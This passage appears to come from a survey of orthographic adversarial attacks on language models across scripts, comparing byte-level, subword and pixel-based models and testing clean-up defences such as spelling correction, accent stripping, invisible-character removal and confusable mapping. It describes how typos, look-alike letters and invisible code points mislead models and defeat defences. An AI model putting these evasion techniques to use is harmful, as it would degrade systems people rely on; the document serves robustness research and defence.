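For a model with the Llama tokenizer, "doctor" is a single unit that appears many times in its training text. If the word is misspelled as "doctro", the model receives three other units, and two of them, "ct" and "ro", also occur inside many unrelated words. A byte-level model receives the same six units for both spellings, with two swapped. Because it learned to build every word from letters, it should more easily connect the misspelling with the right word. It may also connect it with the wrong one. In the HotFlip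 study, changing one letter of "Alps" moved the word's representation close to that of "lips".

A typo can also cause errors without splitting a word into more tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about how many days a week has, and 6 of 14 models then gave a wrong answer, although both words are single tokens. Such typos are fairly rare in English because most misspellings are not words, but in Chinese they are the normal result of replacing a character.

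### One altered word in four scripts

The next table shows what happens to one altered word in each of four languages. The English and Chinese words mean "terrible", the Hindi word means "useless" and the Arabic word means "enjoyable". The subword column shows one plausible way to split the altered word, but the actual pieces depend on the tokenizer's vocabulary.

| Language | Change | Subwords after the change | Characters changed | Bytes changed |
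|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | terrible → terrable | terr + able | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Chinese | 糟糕 → 遭糕 | 遭 + 糕 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Hindi | बेकार → वेकार | वे + कार | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 |
| Arabic | ممتع → مميع | مم + يع | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 |

Both Hindi pieces are common words, meaning "they" and "car". A subword model could therefore receive two familiar units with the wrong meaning, which is worse than receiving the meaningless "terr".

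Judging by the character column, a character-level model seems to have the easiest task in English, where seven of eight characters are unchanged, and the hardest in Chinese, where one of two is. The edit is the same size in each language, but a Chinese character carries more of the information.

The byte column is harder to interpret. In Hindi, only one byte in fifteen changes, because all Devanagari letters and vowel signs have the same first byte and one of only two second bytes. Most of the information is in the third byte, which is the one that changed. The Arabic edit replaces ت with ي, which changes both bytes of the letter, but a different replacement might change only one.

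In the Chinese example, all three bytes of the character change, but some replacements would change only one. Unicode orders its main set of Chinese characters by radical, the component under which a dictionary files a character, so characters with the same radical often begin with the same two bytes. For example, 糟 and 糕 share the radical 米 ("rice") and their first two bytes. A byte-level model may therefore learn that such characters are related. But a typist who picks the wrong character for a pinyin spelling usually picks one with a different radical, so the shared bytes would seldom help with the most common kind of Chinese error.

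### Chinese models that already read characters

The standard Chinese version of BERT treats each Chinese character as one unit. According to the English argument, it should therefore be more robust, and replacing a character does not split a word into smaller pieces. But when it reads 遭糕, a misspelling of 糟糕 ("terrible"), it receives the units for "suffer" and "cake". Both are in its vocabulary, and it has learned a meaning for each from thousands of sentences. An English character-level model is in a better position because the letter a in "terrable" has no meaning of its own to mislead the model.

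The attacks on Chinese models fit this account. Zhang and colleagues replaced characters with other valid characters, which often misled a Chinese version of BERT even under the 20% limit on changes. The character-level English classifier in the HotFlip study was also easy to attack, so reading characters never fully protected a model. But the advantage that researchers expected in English, that the model avoids breaking up known words, does not exist for a Chinese model that already has one unit per character.

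Some other tokenizers do keep most Chinese words whole. Altıntaş and colleagues found that the tokenizer of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, splits only 13% of Chinese words, while that of XGLM, another multilingual model, splits 87%. A model with BLOOM's tokenizer could lose a familiar token for 糟糕 when one character changes, much as an English model loses "doctor". So whether Chinese typos break up words depends more on the tokenizer than on the language.

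### ByT5 and mT5

The best-known evidence for byte-level models comes from *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021). The paper modified mT5, a multilingual Google model that covers more than 100 languages and reads subwords. The resulting model, ByT5, reads bytes directly and needs only 256 units, one for each possible byte, plus three for special purposes.

They tested both models on XNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained the models for this task on English examples only, then tested them in other languages too. In one set of tests, they added noise only at test time, and in another they also trained the models on noisy text. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the versions with 1.23 billion parameters lost to noise. On clean text, mT5 scored 81.1% and ByT5 79.7%.

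| Noise | mT5, test only | ByT5, test only | mT5, training and test | ByT5, training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 10% of characters | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Repeat 20% of characters one to three times | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Capitalise every letter and put spaces around it | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |
| Capitalise every letter | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Give each letter a random case | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

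With dropped characters, mT5 fell to 62.8% and ByT5 to 68.3%, so the byte-level model went from slightly behind to 5.5 points ahead. Of these tests, dropping characters is the most like a character attack. When the models had trained on text with dropped characters, ByT5's score fell only 2 points less than mT5's. mT5 could therefore gain much of ByT5's advantage against this kind of noise through training.

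Each figure in the table is a single number for all languages. XNLI covers 15 languages. Ten use Latin, Cyrillic or Greek letters, and the other five are Arabic, Urdu, Hindi, Thai and Chinese. If every language counts equally, ByT5's average advantage of 6.9 points under dropped characters could be the same in every language, or it could be about 10 points in the first ten and zero in the other five. Dropping 10% of the characters is also more severe noise in Chinese than in English, because it removes more of the content.

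ByT5's largest advantages came from changes in capitalization, and Xue and colleagues ran the last two tests in the table only on languages whose scripts have capital letters. Those tests are evidence about English, Russian or Greek, but not about Hindi, Arabic, Thai or Chinese.

Xue and colleagues compared the two models language by language on clean text and found that the gap between them was fairly stable. The languages in which mT5 did better tended to be those, such as Thai and Telugu, where one subword unit contains many bytes. Script made no consistent difference. The comparison does not show how the gap changes in each language when the text contains errors.

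CharT5, a character-level version with a vocabulary of 47,198 characters, did slightly worse than ByT5 on clean text in all three tasks, for example 79.0% against 79.7% on XNLI. Xue and colleagues suggest that this is because CharT5 uses part of its capacity on rare characters, and because ByT5 does more computation on non-Latin text, which contains more bytes. The noise tests did not include CharT5, so they cannot show whether bytes or characters work better for misspelled Hindi or Chinese text.

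mT5 and ByT5 also differ in more than their input unit. mT5's large vocabulary takes up 42% of its parameters at this size. In ByT5, nearly all of those parameters are in the rest of the network, and the encoder, the part that reads the input, has 36 layers instead of 24. Some of ByT5's robustness may come from its deeper encoder.

### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues removed this difficulty by training 14 models with the same design, the same number of parameters outside the vocabulary (about a billion) and the same mixture of training text, but different tokenizers. One reads bytes with ByT5's method, and the others use tokenizers from models such as GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen-3. Tokens that appear in several vocabularies started training with the same values. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English and 15% each Chinese, Turkish,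 Italian and Farsi.

Farsi, the Iranian form of Persian, uses the Arabic script with a few extra letters. The study therefore covers one logographic script and one abjad, but no alphasyllabic script such as Devanagari.

The tests use 40 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with four possible answers. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and wrote altered versions. The alterations include keyboard slips, errors typical of scanning software, missing letters and missing spaces. The relative drop is the accuracy lost on the altered text divided by the accuracy on the clean text. A drop of 0.20 means the model lost a fifth of its correct answers.

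| Tokenizer | Noise in English | Noise outside English | All kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| BLOOM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Comma | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Aya | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The last column also covers other kinds of change, such as dialect, scientific notation and decorative letters. TokenMonster, whose 32,000 units come from English text alone, did best in that column.

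The models lost more on average outside English, 0.21 against 0.15. The first figure includes an unusual test of missing spaces in Chinese, for which Altıntaş and colleagues wrote the questions in pinyin and ran the syllables together. The average drop on that test was 0.53. The gap does not depend on it, because without it a simple average over the keyboard, scanning and typing errors outside English is still 0.22, against 0.16 for the five English noise tests.

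The script does not explain the gap well either. Keyboard errors caused average drops of 0.18 in English, 0.18 in Italian, 0.19 in Chinese, 0.24 in Turkish and 0.26 in Farsi. Chinese was close to English, while Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet, was close to Farsi. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that noise does the most damage in languages whose words take many endings, because a typo can change how the whole word is split into tokens. In one of their Turkish examples, moving the space by one letter turns "gün sayısı" ("number of days") into "güns ayısı", and the mBERT tokenizer then produces four fragments instead of two familiar units.

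ByT5's drop of 0.18 outside English is smaller than the average, but TokenMonster and BLOOM match it, and in English three subword tokenizers did better than ByT5. ByT5 also started from a lower score in the four other languages, where it answered about 78% of the clean questions correctly, against 82% for the average model. Under attack, both were right on about 64% to 65%. ByT5's lower clean score may be partly because every model trained on the same number of units. A byte is a small unit, so ByT5 trained on only 100 gigabytes of text, while most of the others trained on more than 400.

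### Chinese and Farsi in detail

*TokSuite* breaks down its results by language in its appendix tables, and the next table compares seven of the tokenizers. The "Units" columns give the average number of units per word, so a value near 1 means the tokenizer keeps most words whole. The other columns give the relative drop.

| Tokenizer | Units, Farsi | Farsi keyboard errors | Farsi vowel marks | Units, Chinese | Chinese keyboard errors | Chinese scanning errors |
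|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 7.72 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 5.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| TokenMonster | 7.74 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.92 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 | 4.91 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 3.54 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-3 | 2.45 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| BLOOM | 2.01 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.16 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Aya | 1.85 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.23 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| XGLM | 1.36 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 2.19 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
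| Average of all 14 | | 0.26 | 0.41 | | 0.19 | 0.24 |

On Farsi keyboard errors, ByT5 was exactly average. On Chinese keyboard errors, which replace a character with one that is close to it in sound or on the keyboard, ByT5, Qwen-3 and BLOOM had the smallest drops. The Qwen-3 and BLOOM tokenizers keep most Chinese words whole, so these two models should be among the most vulnerable if breaking up words is the main problem.

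If typos do harm mainly by breaking up whole words, tokenizers that already split words into small pieces should lose less. Of the 14 tokenizers, ByT5, TokenMonster, Phi-3, GPT-2 and Comma split words into the smallest pieces in both Farsi and Chinese. On keyboard errors in Farsi, their average drop was 0.23, against 0.28 for the other nine. In Chinese, both groups averaged 0.19. The explanation from English therefore has weak support in Farsi and none in Chinese, at least for keyboard errors. Altıntaş and colleagues also found no significant correlation between such measures of a tokenizer and robustness in their tests.

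The small effect of Laatyaoui and Saber's Arabic edits may have a cause similar to that of the Farsi result, since their model's English vocabulary already split most Arabic words into single letters.

TokenMonster is a useful comparison for ByT5 because it seems to read Farsi and Chinese nearly byte by byte. Its vocabulary was made for English, and in those two languages it produces almost exactly as many units per word as ByT5. But TokenMonster lost 0.18 on Farsi keyboard errors and ByT5 lost 0.26, while on Chinese scanning errors TokenMonster lost 0.26 and ByT5 only 0.11. Two models that read text in units of about the same size can differ in robustness as much as a byte-level model and a subword model do.

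Vowel marks show a different weakness. Farsi script usually omits short vowels, but writers may add them as small marks above or below the letters. The word for "book", کتاب (ketāb), can also appear as کِتاب, with a mark for the e. Both spellings are correct, and a Farsi reader understands either. Yet adding the marks caused an average drop of 0.41, compared with 0.26 for keyboard errors. ByT5, a byte-level model, dropped by 0.42. It can represent each mark as two extra bytes, but those bytes rarely appeared between the letters of a word in its training data.

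TokenMonster lost only 0.21 on vowel marks. It separates letters from their marks before cutting the text, which probably doesn't explain the result because Farsi vowel marks are already separate code points. Altıntaş and colleagues credit TokenMonster's general robustness to the fact that it tends to cut a word the same way whether or not the word follows a space or starts with a capital. Spaces and capitals aren't involved when a mark appears in the middle of a Farsi word, so the reason for this result remains unclear. Removing the marks before the model reads the text is a possible fix, but it has risks in other scripts.

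ByT5 also had little or no advantage under other changes to Farsi. When the questions were written as if typed on an Arabic keyboard, which lacks some Farsi letters, ByT5 dropped by 0.39, compared with an average of 0.43. When the text contained invisible characters, ByT5 dropped by 0.32, more than the average of 0.24.

Most Chinese readers can follow text in which traditional characters replace the simplified ones used in mainland China, so this replacement tests how models handle valid but unexpected characters. The average drop was only 0.11, but ByT5, a byte-level model that was among the best on Chinese keyboard errors, dropped by 0.18, level with the worst of the subword tokenizers. A model learns how 糟 is related to a replacement from texts that contain both, and the number of bytes the two characters share is a poor substitute for that training.

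### How large the differences between tokenizers really are

The Chinese results come from 485 altered questions divided among 18 kinds of change, or about 27 for each. One question therefore changes accuracy by nearly four percentage points, so drops of 0.11 and 0.14 may differ by a single answer.

Training the same model again also changes the result. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the model with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer from three random starting points, and its drops under noise outside English were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.29. That spread of 0.05 is larger than ByT5's lead of 0.03 over the average tokenizer. When they retrained the model with the Gemma-2 tokenizer on the Llama version's training text instead of its own sample, its drop went from 0.25 to 0.18, the same as ByT5's. They report that most differences between tokenizers are statistically significant, but their main tests resample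 the questions and compare answers from models that they trained once. Such a test can show that two particular models differ, but not that a new pair with the same two tokenizers would differ in the same way.

Larger models also handled noise better. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama version at three sizes:

| Parameters | Noise in English | Noise outside English |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.20 | 0.26 |
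| 1 billion | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 7 billion | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size, except under noise, the part of their benchmark closest to character attacks. Outside English, a 7-billion-parameter subword model lost less performance under noise than the one-billion-parameter ByT5 model. For the other kinds of change they tested, such as decorative letters, size made almost no difference.

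They also tried a method that makes a trained subword model predict one byte at a time. On the model with the Gemma-2 tokenizer, it cut the relative drop under noise outside English from 0.25 to 0.19, but accuracy on clean questions fell from 86% to 65%, so the smaller drop was not a gain.

### Byte Latent Transformer

A newer kind of byte-level model groups bytes as it reads. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from Meta in which a small network estimates how hard each next byte is to predict. A new group, called a patch, begins where the uncertainty is high, typically at the start of a word. A much larger network then processes the patches and does most of the computation. Predictable stretches form long patches and take little compute, and no fixed vocabulary limits what a patch can contain.

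The noise tests used HellaSwag, an English benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. Pagnoni and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with one that used the Llama 3 tokenizer and was trained on the same data. They also compared it with Llama 3.1, which was trained on about 16 times as much text.

| Text | Llama 3 tokenizer, same data | Byte Latent Transformer | Llama 3.1, more data |
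|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.1% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| 10% of characters dropped | 53.8% | 58.2% | 57.3% |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0% | 66.6% | 61.5% |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 45.6% | 57.9% | 61.3% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Average of the five kinds of noise | 56.9% | 64.3% | 64.3% |

The byte-level model beat its direct competitor on every kind of noise, by 7.4 points on average, and matched a subword model that had far more training. But three of the five tests involve capital letters, as in the tests of ByT5. When characters were dropped, which can happen in any script, the byte-level model lost 22.4 points from its clean score and the subword model lost 25.3, a much smaller advantage than the average suggests.

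Pagnoni and colleagues tested many other scripts, but by translating clean text. The byte-level model translated better into English from several languages with little training data, such as Bengali (12.7 versus 4.7 on a version of BLEU) and Georgian (7.4 versus 1.7). These gains show that a fixed vocabulary can handicap a language that was rare in training. They don't show whether the byte-level model handles misspelled Bengali better, and even the higher scores are too low for useful translation.

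Altıntaş and colleagues later tested a one-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer on their own questions. In English, its drop under noise was slightly smaller than that of an ordinary Llama 3.2 model of the same size (0.06 against 0.08), but outside English it was larger (0.23 against 0.18). The comparison is uncertain because the two models were trained on different text. Both also scored poorly in the other four languages without noise, at about 60% for the Byte Latent Transformer and 63% for Llama, against 97% in English.

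The result may be related to how patches form. The network that places the boundaries learns from text, so a typo can produce an unexpected byte and start a new patch mid-word. Altıntaş and colleagues describe patching as a learned form of tokenization that may have similar weaknesses. The effect would be larger for a language that was rare in training, because more of its bytes are hard to predict even without a typo.

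A simpler version of the model has a clearer problem with other scripts. It starts a new patch after every "space-like" byte, which Pagnoni and colleagues define as any byte that is not a Latin letter, a digit or a continuation byte (any byte after the first in a multi-byte character). In Chinese, Hindi or Arabic, the first byte of every character fits this definition, so every patch boundary would fall after a character's first byte and split the character in two.

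### What bytes cost outside the Latin alphabet

Byte-level models are slower in every language because they process more units for the same text, but how much slower depends heavily on the script. Xue and colleagues found that one mT5 unit contains 4.1 bytes on average across their whole training collection, with a range from 2.5 for Maltese to 9.0 for Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. ByT5 therefore processes nine times as many units as mT5 for a Khmer text. The computation a Transformer needs to compare every unit with every other one grows with the square of the length, so that step takes 81 times as much computation.

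A byte limit on input length is also tighter for scripts that need more bytes per character. ByT5 trained on sequences of 1,024 bytes, enough for 1,024 unaccented Latin letters but only 341 Chinese characters or Devanagari code points. A Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a Devanagari code point, so Chinese loses less content than Hindi.

On XNLI, mT5 processed 6.4 to 9.5 times as many examples per second as ByT5, depending on model size. On tasks with single-word inputs, the two were often about equally fast. ByT5 took about 33% longer to train, and a sequence of bytes covered about a quarter as much text as the same number of mT5's tokens.

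The shortage of training text may matter for robustness too. In the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, the model with ByT5's tokenizer was trained on 15 billion bytes of Chinese, or at most about 5 billion characters. The models with large vocabularies were trained on several times as much text for the same number of tokens. A model trained on less Chinese has had fewer chances to learn which character belongs in a given place, which it needs to know to recognise a wrong one.

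Grouping bytes into patches reduces computation. The main version of the Byte Latent Transformer averaged about 4.5 bytes per patch on its training data, similar to the average token length of the Llama 3 tokenizer. That is most of an English word but only about one and a half Chinese characters. Patches may well be even shorter in Chinese text, since Chinese characters are harder to predict than English letters.

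### Models that read pictures of text

Another way to avoid a vocabulary is to give the model an image of the text. According to Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, Salesky and colleagues did this for translation in 2021, drawing a whole sentence as an image and moving a window across it to produce the model's input. PIXEL, by Rust and colleagues (2023), cuts the image into equal squares and learns by filling in squares hidden during training. Yang and colleagues report that both systems resisted noise well.

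Salesky and colleagues' system translates text, and PIXEL is used for tasks that involve understanding text. Yang and colleagues propose a model that continues a text, as chatbots do. It draws each piece of text as a picture 50 pixels wide and 20 high, with shorter pieces in larger type. It turns each picture into a list of numbers and predicts the next piece from an ordinary vocabulary. For comparison, they trained a model of the same design that looks up a list of numbers for each piece instead of drawing the piece. They trained both models only on English books and the English Wikipedia.

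The paper reports a large advantage for the pixel-based model in non-Latin scripts, but this result is for clean text. The measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

| Clean text | Ordinary model | Pixel-based model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 495 | 279 |
| German | 28,857 | 22,387 |
| Russian | 1,302,480 | 298,420 |
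| Chinese | 424,341 | 7,606 |
| Hindi | 228,299 | 6,920 |

The vocabulary has 32,001 entries, so a model that gave every entry the same chance would have a perplexity of 32,001. The ordinary model's perplexity was far higher than that in Chinese and Hindi, so it was confidently wrong. The pixel-based model's perplexity of about 7,000 was better than uniform guessing but still much too high for a model that understands the text. Neither model had learned any Chinese or Hindi, so the comparison provides little evidence about robustness in those languages.

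The noise tests were in English. Yang and colleagues replaced characters with others from a fixed list, as an attacker might replace a Latin letter with a similar Cyrillic one. Replacing 10% of the characters raised the ordinary model's perplexity from 269 to 18,581 and the pixel-based model's from 139 to 185. Replacing half raised them to 79,457 and 485. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, the ordinary model's accuracy fell by 0.6 and the pixel-based model's by 0.3, although a fall of 0.6 is hard to interpret when guessing is right half the time.

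In other scripts, the benefit of a pixel-based model should depend on how closely the altered text resembles the original. Invisible edits, such as storing a Burmese vowel sign twice, don't change the rendered image, so they could not affect such a model. It would also have a good chance of handling a swap between the Gujarati letter ર and the digit ૨, which look alike.

When a Chinese character is replaced with one that sounds the same but looks different, such as 部 for 不, the image changes as much as the text does. A model that reads images has no more information about pronunciation than one that reads characters. In Arabic, by contrast, different words can look almost the same. For example, بيت ("house") and بنت ("girl") differ only in the number and position of their dots. To resist look-alike letters, a model must learn to ignore such small differences, but it may then confuse words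 that Arabic readers tell apart.

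## Do the clean-up defences used for English work in other scripts?

A clean-up defence repairs text before the model reads it. It may correct spelling, remove accents and invisible characters, or replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones. In English these repairs do little harm to normal text, but in other scripts they can turn a correctly spelled word into a different word or nonsense. Most need different rules for each script, and some need different rules for languages that share a script.

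### Spelling correction

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) puts a small word-recognition model in front of the classifier. The recogniser predicts each intended word, and the classifier receives the predictions instead of the original text. The recogniser's input for each word is the first letter, the last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" are therefore the same input, so swapping inner letters has no effect.

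The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. For words outside it, Pruthi and colleagues tried three options: leaving the word unchanged, replacing it with the neutral word "a", or passing it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. The table shows BERT's accuracy on English film-review sentences when an attacker may make one or two edits.

| Defence | Clean text | One edit | Two edits |
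|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second model for unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The second model gave the most accurate corrections, with 6.9% of words wrong against 10.6% for the version that writes "a", but the version that writes "a" protected BERT better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the share of an attacker's possible edits that lead to different inputs for the classifier. Under a mixture of edits, sensitivity was 11.3% when unknown words became "a" and 30.3% when they stayed as they were. Lower sensitivity gives an attacker fewer different inputs to try, and so fewer chances to find one that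 works.

Sensitivity also explains why, without a defence, one edit lowered a character-level model's accuracy by 38 points but a word-level model's by only 21. The word-level model maps most misspellings to the same "unknown" word, a protection that models of Chinese largely lack.

The defence also lowered accuracy on clean text. In a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, replacing unknown words with "a" lowered BERT's accuracy from 89% to 84%, because the recogniser replaced some correctly spelled names.

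The method relies on three features of written English. The first is spaces between words, which Chinese, Japanese and Thai lack. Spaces are sometimes unreliable even in scripts that use them. *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (2026) describes word boundaries in Sindhi, a language of Pakistan and India, as too inconsistent for precise word-based measures. Persian has official spacing rules, but according to *Joint Persian Word Segmentation Correction and Zero-Width Non-Joiner Recognition Using BERT* (2020), few people follow them even in formal writing.

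The second assumption is that the first and last letters are intact. Even in English, the Charmer attack beat this defence once Abad Rocamora and colleagues relaxed the rule against changing those letters, and others like it. Most Chinese words have two characters, so every edit changes the first or the last, which the recogniser relies on most. In Arabic, كتاب ("book") and كاتب ("writer") have the same first and last letters and the same two letters in between, so the recogniser can tell them apart only from the rest of the sentence. English has such pairs too, such as "form" and "from", but Arabic roots probably make them more common.

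The third defence is a closed list of words. The 10,000-word list lacked about 5% of the words in the English test reviews. A list of that size would lack far more in a language like Arabic, where وبكتابهم ("and with their book") is one word, and the defence would turn many of the missing words into "a". A list also catches only misspellings that are not words, so it would not flag مميع ("thinner"), which replaced "enjoyable" in the Arabic attack by Alshemali and Kalita.

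Hindi is a better candidate for these defences because it has spaces between words and the attacked word वेकार (vekār) is not an ordinary word. A Hindi recogniser would therefore have a good chance of restoring बेकार (bekār, "useless").

### Accent stripping

An attacker can add accents to an English word ("terríble"), and removing all accents undoes this. The usual program first decomposes each character, so í becomes i and a separate accent. It then deletes every code point that Unicode classes as a nonspacing mark, a mark that takes up no width of its own. The tokenizer released with BERT in 2018 does this whenever its lowercase setting is on.

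The class of nonspacing marks also contains many vowel signs. In Devanagari it includes the sign for e but not the sign for long ā, which stands beside its consonant and counts as a spacing mark. Accent stripping therefore turns बेकार (bekār) into बकार (bakār), which is not an everyday word. It also deletes the mark that cancels the vowel after a consonant, so हिन्दी (hindī, "Hindi") becomes हिनदी (hinadī). The next table shows what accent stripping does to ordinary words in other languages.

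| Language | Word | After accent stripping |
|---|---|---|
| French | café ("coffee") | cafe, easy to recognise |
| Thai | ผู้ ("person") | ผ, a single consonant |
| Japanese | ガラス (garasu, "glass") | カラス (karasu, "crow") |
| Arabic | سأل ("he asked") | سال ("it flowed") |
| Russian | мой ("my", with a singular noun) | мои ("my", with a plural noun) |
| Korean | 나쁜 ("bad") | looks the same, but is now five code points |
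| Chinese | 糟糕 ("terrible") | unchanged |

The damage to the Japanese, Arabic and Russian words comes from the first step, which splits a character in each word into a letter and a mark. Readers of Japanese or Russian regard that character as a single letter. A program that deleted marks without splitting characters first would leave these three words intact but still ruin the Hindi and Thai ones.

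In Arabic and Persian, removing only the optional short-vowel marks is sensible, but the rule should list those marks instead of covering a whole Unicode class.

Normalisation is a safer way to make marks consistent. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) recommends it partly because it also puts several marks on one letter in a fixed order. In a test on Hindi, normalising the data slightly raised a grammar parser's score, from 87.09 to 87.38 out of 100. The form used in that test, NFKC, can still lose information because it also replaces some characters with others that only resemble them. Altıntaş and colleagues note that it turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2.

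Some tokenizers separate vowel signs from their consonants even without cleaning. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) traces this to rules that split text before tokenization and match only letters, so the marks end up in a separate piece. The paper's fix keeps each mark with the character before it. This leaves the text unchanged, whereas normalisation usually cannot be reversed.

### Invisible characters

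Some code points have no visible shape. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) inserted them into texts to attack translation systems, search engines and classifiers. They also used look-alike letters, control characters that change the order in which text is displayed, and backspaces that hide the character before them. One such edit could significantly worsen a vulnerable model's results, and three could make most models useless. The attacks worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google. Unlike misspellings, invisible edits don't make the text harder to read, so an attacker can add as many as they like.

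Boucher and colleagues concluded that language systems need to clean their input carefully, as other software does. The simplest way is to delete invisible characters before tokenization. *Fall of Giants* (2021) lists 24 "malicious" zero-width characters, but one of them, U+200C, is used in normal Persian spelling.

Persian letters join up like Arabic ones. The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) stops two neighbouring letters from joining but adds no space between them. *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (2025) describes its use before the plural ending, in verb forms and in compound nouns. For example, "houses" is خانه‌ها, with a non-joiner before the ending ها. Omitting it is an error in formal writing, according to *A Comprehensive Approach to Misspelling Correction with BERT and Levenshtein Distance* (2024), although people often leave it out or type a space instead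 in informal texts.

Deleting the non-joiner can also change the meaning. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of نامه‌ای ("a letter"), which becomes نامهای ("names of") without its non-joiner. The standard spelling of "names of" also has a non-joiner, one letter earlier, so the clean-up would turn two correctly spelled words into the same string.

Researchers who work with Persian disagree about what to do instead. *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026) studied texts in Dari, the Afghan variety of Persian, and found non-joiners in 38% of the responses. It advises replacing the non-joiners with spaces, which keeps the letters apart but cuts one word into two. *Automatic Real-word Error Correction in Persian Text* (2024) does the reverse, changing spaces into non-joiners where the spelling requires them. This takes knowledge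 of the language, so the system uses a dictionary of correct forms. Either method makes the text more consistent, but it helps a model only if the model's training text followed the same convention.

Several alphasyllabic scripts also need invisible characters. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its zero-width non-joiner. The Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner, and the Unicode Consortium calls the word's appearance without it unacceptable. Tamil needs such a character in only one specific case, so a clean-up program for Tamil can safely delete nearly all of them. In Tamil text, *grapheme-kit* (2026), a set of tools for measuring text in graphemes, deletes both joiners and non-joiners. It has separate rules for Sinhala, which correct the order and combination of marks.

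The Unicode standard has a more precise rule for identifiers, which are names such as web addresses and user names. It allows a non-joiner only between two letters that would otherwise join, or after the mark that would otherwise fuse two consonants in an alphasyllabic script. It allows a joiner only after that mark, and not before a vowel sign. Applied to running text, this rule would delete every non-joiner from English, where letters do not join, and keep the one in نامه‌ای.

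In Persian, the non-joiners that pass the rule usually have a visible effect, because they break a connection between letters. Attackers could still exploit them where ordinary writers are inconsistent. For example, they could leave out the non-joiner in "houses", and a reader would see a familiar informal spelling while the model might receive different tokens. In Tamil, most sequences the rule allows look the same with and without the invisible character, so an attacker could still make many invisible edits.

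### Look-alike characters

The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of confusable characters, which maps each one to a standard look-alike, called its prototype. The Cyrillic с, for example, maps to the Latin c, and œ maps to the two letters o and e. To compare two strings, a program computes a "skeleton" of each in four steps:

1. It decomposes the characters.
2. It deletes the invisible ones.
3. It replaces every character with its prototype.
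4. It decomposes the result again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are the same. For text that includes right-to-left scripts, the program first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen. Under this method, "paypal" and a version with two Cyrillic а's are confusable.

The standard says that programs should "definitely not" use the mapping to normalise identifiers, and that a skeleton is unsuitable for display because it mixes scripts. Feeding the skeleton to the model would also damage ordinary text. The Russian word сахар ("sugar") would become "caxap", in Latin letters. The list pairs the Arabic letter alef, a vertical stroke, with the Latin l, so كتاب ("book") would contain a Latin letter. English text would be damaged too, since the digit 1 has the same prototype as l.

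The list does not help much with the attacks on Chinese described earlier. The Consortium removed pairs that always look different at normal sizes, which excludes characters that only sound alike, such as 部 and 不. According to the standard, the list needs more work for the scripts of South and Southeast Asia. The list can map one code point to another or to a sequence, but it cannot record that two different sequences look the same. For example, two spellings of the Tamil word "shri" begin with different letters but look identical on some common systems. Kaing and colleagues filled this gap for their noise tests by comparing pictures of marks.

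Look-alikes also occur in normal text within one script. Arabic and Persian have different code points for the letters k and y, and people often type the wrong one. The Dari study used a keyword search to record which topics each response mentioned. Because of such mismatches, six topics appeared absent from every response, including school closures, which 442 responses mentioned. Some clean-up is therefore necessary even without an attacker.

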